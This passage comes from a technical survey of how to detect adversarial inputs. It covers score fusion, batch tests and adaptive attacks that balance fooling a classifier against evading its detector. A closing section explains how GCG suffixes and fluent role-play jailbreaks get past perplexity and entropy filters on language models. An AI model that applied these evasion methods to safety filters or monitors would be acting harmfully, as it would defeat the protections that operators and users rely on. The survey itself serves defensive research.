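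If the two scores were independent, a threshold of 5.99 would give a false positive rate of 5%. One score could exceed this threshold alone if it lay in the highest or lowest 0.7% of benign values, and two could exceed it together if each lay in the highest or lowest 4%. If the scores always had the same rank, the threshold would have to be 7.68 to keep that rate. The method sets the threshold on a separate set of benign images so that we don't have to assume a correlation. With 5,000 images in that set and a target of 5%, the detector flagged 5.6% of new benign images. With only 100, the rate averaged 5.3% but had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between samples.

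Squaring makes an unusually low score count as much as an unusually high one. This helps with a signal such as entropy, which PGD often lowers, but only if equally low values are rare among benign inputs. If 10% of benign images have an entropy at least as low as the attacked image's, the Gaussian value is −1.28 and its square is only 1.6. If attacks only raise the score, squaring also wastes part of the allowed false positive rate on low scores.

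### What rank fusion gained

Fusion seldom beat the better of the two scores. These are some of the AUCs:

| Dataset and attack | Recovery Testing | Logit-layer Testing | Fused |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.999 | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10, Square Attack | 0.854 | 0.975 | 0.960 |
| ImageNet, FGSM | 0.943 | 0.962 | 0.976 |
| ImageNet, PGD | >0.999 | 0.979 | >0.999 |
| ImageNet, Carlini-Wagner | 0.922 | 0.941 | 0.912 |

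In this table, fusion clearly beat both scores only for FGSM on ImageNet, and did worse than both for Carlini-Wagner on ImageNet. Its main benefit is that the defender doesn't have to know in advance which score will work. On CIFAR-100, the researchers tested four networks against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The lowest average AUC for any network was 0.957 with Recovery Testing, 0.913 with Logit-layer Testing and 0.973 with the fused score. The fused score beat both others on one network and was within 0.005 of the better one on the other three.

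The size of the attack also affects which score works better. Recovery Testing generally improved as the attack grew larger, while Logit-layer Testing often got worse, so the fused score varied less than either.

### Learning the weights

Rank fusion needs only benign data, but it gives every score the same weight. Logistic regression learns a weight for each score from labelled normal and attacked inputs. It computes

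p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼsⱼ)))

where sⱼ are the scores, βⱼ their weights and p the estimated probability of an attack. Because p rises whenever the sum does, this small classifier ranks inputs exactly as a weighted sum would. It can correct for different units and directions, but it can't learn that both very high and very low values of one score are suspicious unless the designer adds a term such as its square.

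*Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) introduced ENAD, which uses logistic regression to combine LID, the Mahalanobis distance and a one-class support vector machine (SVM). The SVM learns a boundary around the features of normal training images and scores a new image by its position relative to that boundary. Each of the three detectors produces one score per layer, so using four layers gives the regression 12 inputs.

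The three detectors often caught different attacked images, so combining them could improve detection. The most useful layer also varied. On one network, the middle layers were best for detecting FGSM and the last layer was best for BIM, while the best layer for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner depended on the dataset.

Craighero and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network, dataset and attack. When they fitted the weights on the attack used in the test, ENAD had the highest AUC in 22 of them. The gains were largest for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, because the single detectors already caught nearly all FGSM images. Like Lee and colleagues, the researchers also fitted all the detectors on FGSM and tested them on other attacks. These are some of the AUCs for a DenseNet:

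| Test | Fitted on | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class SVM | ENAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 0.852 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.894 |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.699 | 0.829 | 0.828 | 0.827 |
| BIM, CIFAR-100 | BIM | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| BIM, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | 0.315 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.603 |

With weights learned from FGSM, ENAD was best in only 7 of 18 tests, while the one-class SVM alone was best in 9. The fall to 0.603 probably came from LID, which was fitted on FGSM and tended to rank clean inputs as more suspicious than BIM ones. The regression had given LID a large weight, so its errors outweighed two detectors that still worked well. Craighero and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights for unknown attacks may be impossible, and suggest averaging or voting instead.

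### Flagging either kind of uncertainty

Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) propose a version of the "any" rule for out-of-distribution images in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*. They flag an input if its entropy is above one threshold or its density under the training data is below another. They treat high entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and low density as epistemic uncertainty, so their epistemic signal is an anomaly score rather than mutual information.

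They illustrated the idea with two crescent-shaped classes of points and three clusters of unfamiliar points. The Mahalanobis distance found only the cluster far from the training data, while low softmax confidence found only points near the boundary between the classes. Together, these two signals detected 63% of the unfamiliar points while accepting 95% of normal ones. A second pair of signals measured disagreement among the labels of neighbouring points and the error in reconstructing a point from its class's main directions of variation. This pair detected 96%, and all four signals together detected 99.5%.

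In the experiments on images, Kaur and colleagues did not use the "either" rule but added the two uncertainties of each pair with weights, then combined the pairs with logistic regression. In a weighted sum, a very low entropy can offset a large distance from the training data, so an attack that makes the model confident could hide a high anomaly score that would trigger the "either" rule.

The combination still did well on unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the shares of house numbers detected at a false positive rate of 5% were:

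| Signal | Detected |
|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 53% |
| ODIN, a modified softmax confidence | 73% |
| Mahalanobis distance and ODIN | 77% |
| Both pairs of signals | 83% |

The researchers fitted these weights on a small sample of normal and unfamiliar images. When they replaced the unfamiliar images with FGSM images, the combination beat the Mahalanobis distance by this measure on CIFAR-10 networks, but not on a network trained on house numbers. They did not measure how well the method detects attacks.

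### Testing a batch of inputs

A detector can also collect evidence from many inputs before deciding. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones, using two statistics computed from the classifier's features.

The global statistic compares how spread out the images are in the reference set and in the batch. The similarity function used here gives 1 when an image is compared with itself, so the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of different images. If the average similarity is 0.7 in the reference set and 0.5 in the batch, the spreads are 0.3 and 0.5, and the statistic is the squared difference, 0.04. An attack can change the batch's spread without changing its average features much.

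The local statistic measures how each image's features respond to noise. The detector adds 200 samples of slight random noise to an image and computes the covariance matrix of the resulting features. It then compares the batch's matrices with those of the reference set.

USAD merges the two statistics with a formula like the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for their variances and correlation in clean data. Suppose both statistics equal 2, measured in standard deviations. The merged value is 8 if they are uncorrelated but only 4.4 if their correlation is 0.8, because the second statistic then adds little new evidence. If one equals 2 and the other 0, the merged value is 4 without correlation and 11.1 with a correlation of 0.8, because strongly correlated statistics rarely differ this much.

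A permutation test sets the threshold. It mixes the batch with the reference set, randomly divides the images into two new groups and recomputes the merged statistic, repeating this 100 times. The detector flags the batch if the original statistic exceeds the 95th percentile of the recomputed values. If the batch is clean, the original division is no different from a random one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee requires the reference images to come from the same distribution as the normal traffic.

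For PGD with a budget of 4/255 against a CIFAR-10 network, USAD flagged every batch of ten attacked images. An earlier test that compares average features, SAMMD, flagged 29%. USAD's false alarm rate was 3.8% on clean batches of 50. Its advantage over its own components was less consistent. When the researchers mixed clean images into the batches of 50, the shares of batches flagged were:

| Clean images in the batch | Global statistic | Local statistic | USAD |
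|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| 60% | 99.8% | 14% | 90% |
| 80% | 78% | 7% | 35% |
| 100% | 6.0% | 5.6% | 3.8% |

When 80% of the images were clean, adding the nearly useless local statistic lowered the detection rate by more than half. But the local statistic did better than the global one against FGSM on a different type of network, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. There, the global statistic flagged between 53% and 81% of attacked batches, depending on the budget, while the local statistic and USAD flagged them all.

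The choice of weights mattered less than the choice of statistics. Against PGD with a budget of 1/255, USAD flagged 80% of batches, compared with 75% for an equal-weight sum and 77% for the global statistic alone. In a separate test at the same budget, adding a third statistic based on average features lowered USAD's detection rate from 77% to 61%. A statistic that doesn't change under an attack still adds random variation, so the threshold has to be higher.

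Attacks are much harder to detect when they affect only a small share of images. With PGD at 8/255 and 10% of images attacked, USAD flagged 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. With 1% attacked, it flagged at most 9% of batches of any size, close to the 5% false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues calculate that when the share of attacked images halves, detection requires an effective sample about four times as large. The effective sample size depends on both the batch and the reference set, so enlarging only the batch soon helps little. With a reference set of 100 images, a batch of 1,000 gives an effective sample only 2.7 times as large as a batch of 50.

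Harmless changes can also trigger the test. On a newer collection of ordinary photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, the global statistic flagged 9.8% of batches and the local one 7.8%. With the threshold adjusted to flag only 1% of these batches, each statistic still detected more than 99% of fully attacked PGD batches at 4/255.

A batch test can't determine whether a particular input is adversarial. A flagged batch of 50 images might contain only 5 attacked ones, so rejecting the whole batch would discard mostly ordinary inputs. An unflagged batch could still contain a single attacked image. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images by their contribution to each statistic, but the false alarm guarantee applies only to the batch. They suggest using the test to decide when to run a detector that examines each input separately.

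## Attacks that take the detector into account

Most published detection rates come from attacks that ignore the detector. They measure how often one attack happens to produce a suspicious image, not how hard it is to find an altered image that fools the model and still looks normal to the detector. An attacker needs only one such image. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of evading the detector, an attacker would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 60 attempts. An attacker who knows how the detector computes its score can search far more efficiently, so a detector meant for security needs to be tested against adaptive attacks.

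### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took their ten detectors from seven papers published over about a year. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who didn't know about them. This was partly because the designers had tested them with weak attacks. A detection network that read the classifier's hidden layers caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught only 81%, at a false positive rate of 28%.

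Against an attacker who knew everything about the detector, five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. Carlini and Wagner measured how far the attacker had to change an image, on average, to get past both the classifier and the detector:

| Detector | Dataset | L2 change, no detector | L2 change, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra class for attacks | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
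| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Detection network on hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Dropout uncertainty | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Dropout uncertainty, measured as the variance of the predictions over 30 passes, was the hardest to evade. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make a change about five times as large as without the detector, and it was the only detector that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. But people still couldn't see the change, which had an L2 size of 1.1, smaller than the 1.7 produced by altering every colour value by 8/255.

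Kernel density did as well as dropout on handwritten digits, but it failed on CIFAR-10 even when the attack didn't take the detector into account. The attacked image had a higher density than its original in 80% of cases, whereas Feinman and colleagues had usually found a lower density with FGSM and BIM. Whether the density rises or falls therefore depends on the attack, and the same is true of entropy.

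Another detector worked on digits because the border pixels of a normal digit image are almost always exactly zero, and the attack had made some of them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise against testing only on digits. They also ask designers to report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%.

### When the attacker's two goals conflict

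An adaptive attacker tries to make the model give a wrong answer without triggering the detector. These goals can conflict. For example, moving an image from one class to another takes it across a boundary where the model is uncertain, so a small change towards the wrong class may also raise the image's uncertainty score. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on how the attacker weights the two goals.

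Adaptive tests are easy to get wrong because the attack has to both fool the model and evade the detector. If the tester puts too much weight on fooling the model, the image does so but the detector flags it. If the tester puts too much weight on evasion, the image passes the detector but the model still classifies it correctly. Either way, the tester counts a success for the defence, although a better balanced attack might have defeated it.

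Carlini and Wagner had trouble balancing the attacker's two goals, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, when they attacked a detector based on dropout. In their first adaptive test, the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. They found that its score varied so widely that no fixed weight suited both goals. After they reformulated the attacker's objective, 98% of attacks succeeded against the same detector. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues showed that four more published detectors failed when attacks balanced the two goals better.

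*A Few Large Shifts* measured the conflict directly, using 1,000 images on which PGD had already fooled a CIFAR-10 network. For each image, it compared the gradient that favours a wrong answer with the gradient that lowers the Recovery Testing score. The cosine similarity was negative for 99.8% of the images, with a median of −0.76, so the attacker's goals conflict strongly for this score. The gradients that lower the detector's own two scores, Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing, conflicted on only some images, with a median cosine similarity of −0.05.

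The conflict gave limited protection. The paper reports robust accuracy, which is the share of images, among those classified correctly before the attack, for which the attacker fails to get a wrong answer past the detector. At a false positive rate of 5%, the results for the fused score were:

| Adaptive attack | L∞ budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed to balance the two goals | 0.01 (about 2.6/255) | 75.4% |
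| Designed to balance the two goals | 8/255 | 33.7% |
| Weighted sum of the two goals | 8/255 | 20.7% to 23.4%, depending on the weight |

The same detector had AUCs above 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against attackers who ignored it. The simple weighted sum was also the stronger attack at 8/255, so testers should report the lowest robust accuracy from several attacks instead of relying on one well-designed method.

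The size of the budget can change which detector looks better. BEYOND, an earlier detector that relies on a large separate network, reached 88.4% at the smaller budget, well above the fused score, but only 13.8% at the larger one.

If the operator accepts a higher false positive rate, rejecting half of all normal images, robust accuracy against the weighted sum rises to between 69% and 75%. The paper also reports robust accuracy of 97.6% against an attack that uses 1,000 queries and no gradients, but that attack queried only the classifier and did not try to evade the detector.

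### Wrong answers with normal uncertainty

An adaptive attack can evade an uncertainty detector only if some attacked inputs do not have unusual uncertainty. In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for inputs that a model misclassifies with more than 95% confidence and with no more uncertainty than it had about the original input.

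One study attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty changes smoothly with the input, on two-class tasks such as telling spam from ordinary email or the digit 3 from 8. The attack always changed the label, although the confidence was often about 94.8%, just below the target. Requiring the uncertainty to stay low barely increased the size of the change to the input. For 3 against 8, the average L2 change rose from 0.029 to 0.030.

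Grosse and colleagues then gave the altered inputs to Bayesian neural networks, which had played no part in the attack. These networks were often confident and had low uncertainty when they were wrong. In contrast, they were usually uncertain about the images they misclassified from a Carlini-Wagner attack on an ordinary network. Grosse and colleagues conclude that confidence and uncertainty measures can't serve as a defence. The experiment proves that some adversarial inputs evade these measures, but the tasks were tiny, with only 750 training examples for the Gaussian process, so the results give little indication of how much harder the attack becomes on realistic images.

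Malinin and Gales studied a harder task in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*. They trained four kinds of CIFAR-10 model: an ordinary network, the same network with dropout, a prior network, and a prior network also trained on FGSM images. The detector used entropy for the ordinary network and mutual information for the others.

They also argued that an attack should count as successful only if it both changes the prediction and evades the detector, because separate rates for each don't show how many attacks do both. They set the detection threshold so that this joint success rate equalled the share of clean images rejected. At that threshold, a rate above 50% means that the detector rejects clean images more often than attacked ones.

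Even when the attacker ignored the detector, BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% against the ordinary network and dropout. The highest rate was 80% against the prior network and 15% against the one trained on FGSM images.

In the adaptive test, the attacker used MIM to replace the predicted class with the second most likely one while leaving the uncertainty unchanged. Against the ordinary network, the attack produced the chosen class almost every time, as expected, since swapping the probabilities of two classes doesn't change the entropy. Dropout did better. Against the two prior networks, the attack produced the chosen class only 45% and 40% of the time, after many more steps, and the AUC fell by about 0.10.

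Malinin and Gales go too far when they take this as evidence that, with suitable uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks are not a great security concern. An attack that succeeds 40% of the time is a serious threat to most systems. The perturbation size of 40, presumably on the scale from 0 to 255, favours the attacker because it is five times the usual budget. But they used only one attack method, with at most 100 steps, and they themselves call for stronger tests.

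Adaptive attacks crafted on one network also failed to transfer to networks trained from other random starts, and all four kinds of model detected them. Carlini and Wagner had found the opposite with dropout on handwritten digits, where 90% of their adaptive attacks transferred to a network trained on different data. Allowing a 15% larger change to the image raised this to 98%. Their attack had to work for any random setting of the dropout, which probably made it transfer better. When an attack fails to transfer, the cause may therefore be how the attack was made more than the strength of the detector.

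### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Some attackers don't need the model to give a wrong answer. If a hospital sends uncertain scans to a doctor, an attacker could raise the uncertainty of every scan to overload the staff, or lower it so that the doctor never sees a doubtful case. These attacks only need to change the uncertainty, so they avoid the conflict between causing a wrong answer and evading the detector.

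In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that lower uncertainty whether or not the prediction is right. On CIFAR-10, with budgets up to 8/255, these attacks reduced uncertainty more effectively than attacks that also had to cause an error, and they left accuracy intact. At the largest budget, the variance of a five-network ensemble fell to about one millionth. When dropout was built into training, the variance started at a similar level but fell only to about one ten-thousandth.

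The deep ensemble was the easiest method to manipulate and dropout the hardest, which surprised the researchers. One likely reason is that the ensemble has five fixed networks, so the attacker can design a change that works against all of them. Dropout uses new random versions of the network at every test, so the change has to work on versions the attacker hasn't sampled. Ledda and colleagues suggest that a larger ensemble would be more robust. The earlier evidence that disagreement is more useful between separately trained networks than between dropout samples came from attacks that didn't try to manipulate the disagreement.

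In a further test, 600 CIFAR-10 images were mixed with 900 from CIFAR-100, and only the unfamiliar ones were attacked. Without an attack, all the methods tended to reject the unfamiliar images first. As the attack grew stronger, the methods began to reject the familiar images first.

Ledda and colleagues also tested DUQ, a single-network detector for which the goals of changing the label and evading detection hardly conflict. DUQ classifies an image by the nearest class centre in its feature space and uses the distance to that centre as its uncertainty. Moving an image towards a wrong centre changes the label and then lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker needs no additional perturbation to evade detection.

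Raising a model's uncertainty can be easier than lowering it. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) trained a small Bayesian neural network on handwritten digits and used images of letters as unfamiliar inputs. They altered digits to raise their entropy and letters to lower it. An L2 change of 0.5 was enough to make digits look unfamiliar, while lowering the entropy of letters took stronger perturbations and worked less well. When the researchers kept only the inputs with the lowest entropy, as a cautious operator might, the attack sharply reduced accuracy regardless of how many they kept.

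A plausible explanation is that an image needs only to reach a boundary between classes for its entropy to rise. To lower the entropy of a letter, the attacker must instead make most of the sampled networks confident in the same digit. But the asymmetry isn't universal. Kopetzki and colleagues attacked the differential entropy of networks that predict a Dirichlet distribution, using CIFAR-10 as familiar data and house numbers as unfamiliar data. With an L2 change of 0.5, the areas under the precision-recall curve were:

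| Network | No attack | Uncertainty of familiar images raised | Uncertainty of unfamiliar images lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 0.818 | 0.224 | 0.233 |
| Prior network | 0.544 | 0.179 | 0.195 |
| DDNet | 0.828 | 0.289 | 0.208 |
| Evidential network | 0.803 | 0.217 | 0.346 |

The worst possible value in this test is about 0.15, so both kinds of attack mostly reversed the ranking. Raising uncertainty did clearly more damage to the evidential network, but lowering it did more damage to DDNet.

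Attackers can cause false alarms by making small changes to legitimate inputs that raise the model's uncertainty. If an operator rejects every input with high entropy, attackers can block legitimate inputs this way even if they can't make the model give a wrong answer.

### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool, and it also makes it less confident. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, derive this for two classes and unlimited training data. Let z be the true probability of class A for some input, and let β be the largest amount by which an attacker can shift the predicted probability. An ordinary network minimises its loss by predicting z. An adversarially trained one minimises its loss under attack by predicting

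α = z − β(2z − 1)

which is closer to 0.5. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the network predicts 0.82, and its entropy is 0.471 instead of 0.325.

The paper defines the uncertainty span as the range of entropies that an attacker can reach by altering an input within the budget. In this example, the attacker can move the prediction between 0.72 and 0.92, which moves the entropy between 0.279 and 0.593. If an attack could push the prediction anywhere, as it often can with an ordinary network, the entropy could take any value from 0 to 0.693. The paper concludes from this analysis and from tests on 23 adversarially trained image classifiers that defending the prediction also makes its uncertainty harder to manipulate. But the derivation covers only entropy, and a network that is less confident on clean images isn't necessarily better at distinguishing them from attacked ones.

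In *A Few Large Shifts*, combining the fused score with an adversarially trained classifier raised robust accuracy against the weighted-sum attack at 8/255 from 21–23% to more than 93%, at a false positive rate of 5%. Most of this gain seems to come from the classifier, because the detector has fewer attacks to catch when fewer altered images change the prediction. The same change of classifier also helped two earlier detectors. At a false positive rate of 25%, it raised robust accuracy from 19% to 93% for BEYOND and from 19% to 75% for the other.

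The benefit doesn't extend reliably to unfamiliar inputs. Kopetzki and colleagues used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and proves that the combined decision stays the same within a certain distance. They measured how many images a detector provably assigned to the right side, familiar or unfamiliar. For the prior network at the lowest noise level, the shares were:

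| Training | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2% | 3.7% |
| With attacks on the label | 99.8% | 0% |
| With attacks on the uncertainty | 1.1% | 99.2% |

Adversarial training moved this network from one extreme to the other without making it good at both. The other networks showed a trade-off too, usually a milder one. Part of the effect may come from the threshold, because noise can push the scores of nearly all images to the same side of it.

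### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any detector that withstands all perturbations up to a given size can be used to construct a classifier that withstands all perturbations up to half that size. Rejecting an adversarial image is therefore closer in difficulty to classifying it correctly than it seems.

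Suppose a model with a detector is robust for an image x at a budget of 8/255. This means that it accepts x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within 8/255. The new classifier receives an altered version within 4/255 of x and works in two steps:

1. If the detector accepts the altered image, the classifier uses the model's label.
2. If not, the classifier searches for any accepted image within 4/255 of the altered one and uses that image's label.

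The search always finds an accepted image, because x itself is within 4/255 and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 away from x, and every accepted image within that distance has the right label, so the new classifier is correct. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Conversely, given a classifier that is robust at 4/255, one can build a detector that rejects any image with a differently classified neighbour within 4/255. Let x be a clean image on which the classifier is robust. If the detector accepted an image within 8/255 of x that had the wrong label, every image within 4/255 of the accepted one would also have that wrong label, including the point halfway to x. But the halfway point is within 4/255 of x, where the classifier is always right, so the detector must reject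 every such image. It also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

Neither construction is practical, because searching all nearby images would take far too long for a real network. Tramèr instead uses the proof to check whether a claim is plausible. The construction needs no additional training data, only more computation on each input, and researchers don't know how to make classifiers much more robust that way. If a detector's results imply a far better classifier than anyone has built, the detector probably hasn't been tested against a strong enough attack, though it could be a breakthrough.

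Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He estimated the robust accuracy that each one implied by subtracting its false positive rate, its miss rate and the model's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the result exceeded that of the best classifier at half the budget. They include three of the best-known anomaly detectors:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Implied robust accuracy | Best classifier at half the budget |
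|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, L2 of 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, L∞ of 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feinman and colleagues' detector | CIFAR-10, L2 of 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |

Many of the original papers reported only how well their detectors caught certain fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as if they covered all attacks. The comparison therefore shows that the reported numbers are very unlikely to hold against an adaptive attacker, not that they were wrong.

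Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theory. The best certified detector in his comparison had a robust accuracy of 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. At twice those budgets, the figures were 32% and 33%.

The check also works on newer results. If the adversarially trained classifier in *A Few Large Shifts* labels 85% of clean images correctly, its robust accuracy of 93.3% implies a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 0.85 × 0.933 − 0.05, or 74%, at 4/255. The combined defence passes because this is below the 79% that Tramèr gives as the best result at that budget when he wrote. Passing doesn't prove the 93.3% figure, since a stronger attack could still lower it.

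The proof applies only to distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. L2 and L∞ obey it, but the size of the altered region, which is the usual measure of a patch attack, does not, so the proof doesn't cover patches. The check also requires a false positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so an AUC alone is not enough.

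The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors either, since a detector could still withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can. The proof also covers every altered image within the budget, including ones no real attacker would find. A detector could fail Tramèr's standard and still stop attackers who can make only a few queries, can't access the model's weights, or don't know the detector exists.

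## Flagging adversarial prompts to language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and it writes an answer by picking one token at a time. Predicting each token is therefore a classification with tens of thousands of classes, so entropy has one value per token instead of one per input.

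An attacker of a language model wants a forbidden answer, such as instructions for a crime, rather than a wrong label. A prompt designed to get such an answer from a model trained to refuse is called a jailbreak. Attacks on images usually make only small changes so that people don't notice them. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that people don't check prompts in this way, so an attacker gains little by keeping the change small. Success is also harder to measure, because someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, while a program can check whether an image's label changed. Some studies skip this step and count every harmful request as an attack, even if the model would have refused it.

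### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a prompt of n tokens, where p(xₜ) is the probability the model gave to token xₜ after seeing the tokens before it,

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ))

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 1/0.0025, or about 4.5. If each token had a probability of 0.001, the perplexity would be 1,000, as if each token were drawn at random from 1,000 equally likely ones.

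Perplexity depends on which tokens actually appear, so it is an anomaly score. Token-level entropy is an uncertainty score, computed only from the model's prediction before each token appears. After "The capital of France is", a model is almost certain of the next word, so the entropy is low. If the next word is "banana", the perplexity rises sharply, but the entropy at that position stays low.

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives three examples of perplexity computed with GPT-2, an early language model. The perplexity is 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad", and 1,045 for the misspelled "This film is goodd". The typo doesn't change the meaning, but it raises perplexity much more than replacing "good" with "bad" does, so perplexity is a poor guide to a prompt's meaning.

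### Filters for gibberish

The first perplexity filters, from 2023, targeted an attack called GCG. It uses the model's gradients to find a string of tokens that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The string usually looks like gibberish. Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 that nearly 90% of these strings had a perplexity above 1,000, according to *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026). They also found that a perplexity threshold alone could cause many false alarms, as the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) notes, so they trained a small classifier on both the perplexity and the length of the prompt.

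Jain and colleagues tested two filters on five language models. One flagged a prompt if its overall perplexity exceeded a threshold, and the other flagged it if the perplexity of any block of ten tokens did. They set each threshold at the highest value found in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so every request in AdvBench would pass. At most 1% of GCG prompts passed the first filter on any model, and none passed the second.

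The filters also raised false alarms on ordinary instructions from a dataset called AlpacaEval. Averaged over the five models, the first filter flagged 6.3% of these instructions and the second flagged 8.9%. The second filter's rate ranged from 2.5% to 16.2% across models. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for rejecting prompts outright, but suggested using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks.

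Fluent jailbreaks, which may use a fictional scenario or ask the model to play a character, contain no gibberish for a perplexity filter to detect. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 such prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested them on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They scored every combination of prompt and model at five perplexity thresholds. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, although 346 contained a successful jailbreak.

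This failure follows partly from how the researchers defined the jailbreaks they studied, as fluent prompts with ordinary perplexity. The result still matters because people share such prompts publicly and some of them work. Without a defence, one model complied with 56 of the 100 prompts, another with 24, and the other four with none. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence and 11.5% with a filter that never flagged a prompt, so differences of this size between defences in the study are probably noise.

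Perplexity therefore detects one family of attacks almost perfectly but misses another entirely. The anomaly scores for images also worked on only some attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a report on Google's Gemini models, says perplexity filters are likely to work only on prompts that people can't interpret, and that a single threshold may not suit all topics.

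### How entropy changes along a prompt

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested whether the order of a prompt's entropy values contains information that their average loses. They measured entropy at eight evenly spaced layers in each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers), Qwen3-8B (36) and Gemma-7b (28). Intermediate layers don't normally produce token probabilities, so the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step directly to an earlier layer's activations to get probabilities.

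They computed several scores from the entropy values, including:

- the average entropy;
- Kendall's τ, the rank correlation between entropy and position in the prompt;
- monotonicity, the share of steps from one token to the next in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts.

Suppose the entropies at five positions are 6, 5, 5.5, 3 and 2. The average is 4.3 and τ is −0.8, because entropy falls in nine of the ten pairs of positions. If falling entropy is typical of harmful prompts, monotonicity is 0.75. Reversing the order leaves the average unchanged but changes τ to 0.8 and monotonicity to 0.25.

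The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. The main harmless prompts came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, and from the harmless part of WildJailbreak. The table shows AUCs averaged over the six pairs of harmful and harmless datasets, with equal numbers of prompts from each:

| Score and layer | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average entropy, about 69% of the way through | 0.663 | 0.861 | 0.657 |
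| Kendall's τ, same layer | 0.798 | 0.752 | 0.796 |
| Monotonicity, same layer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| Average entropy, last measured layer | 0.912 | 0.919 | 0.638 |

At the intermediate layer, both trend scores beat average entropy on Llama and Gemma. On Qwen, average entropy did better than τ but worse than monotonicity. The main advantage of τ was that its AUC varied less between models.

At the last layer, average entropy had AUCs above 0.91 on Llama and Qwen, so the paper's conclusion that it carries little information doesn't hold there. On Llama, it even beat monotonicity, which had an AUC of 0.865. These AUCs may be somewhat too high. None of the AUCs in the paper's layer-by-layer tables is below 0.5, which suggests that the researchers chose the better direction for each score after seeing the results.

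The trend scores worked best at layers about 50% to 85% of the way through the models. The AUC of τ fell from 0.798 at the intermediate layer to 0.718 at the last layer on Llama, and from 0.796 to 0.458 on Gemma, but hardly changed on Qwen. Entropy tended to fall from the start to the end of harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but to rise in Gemma, so although the method requires no training, an operator still needs labelled examples to find the direction for each model.

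The results were much worse with the harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, which cover sensitive subjects such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The average AUC of monotonicity fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma. It was 0.090 against StrongREJECT on Llama.

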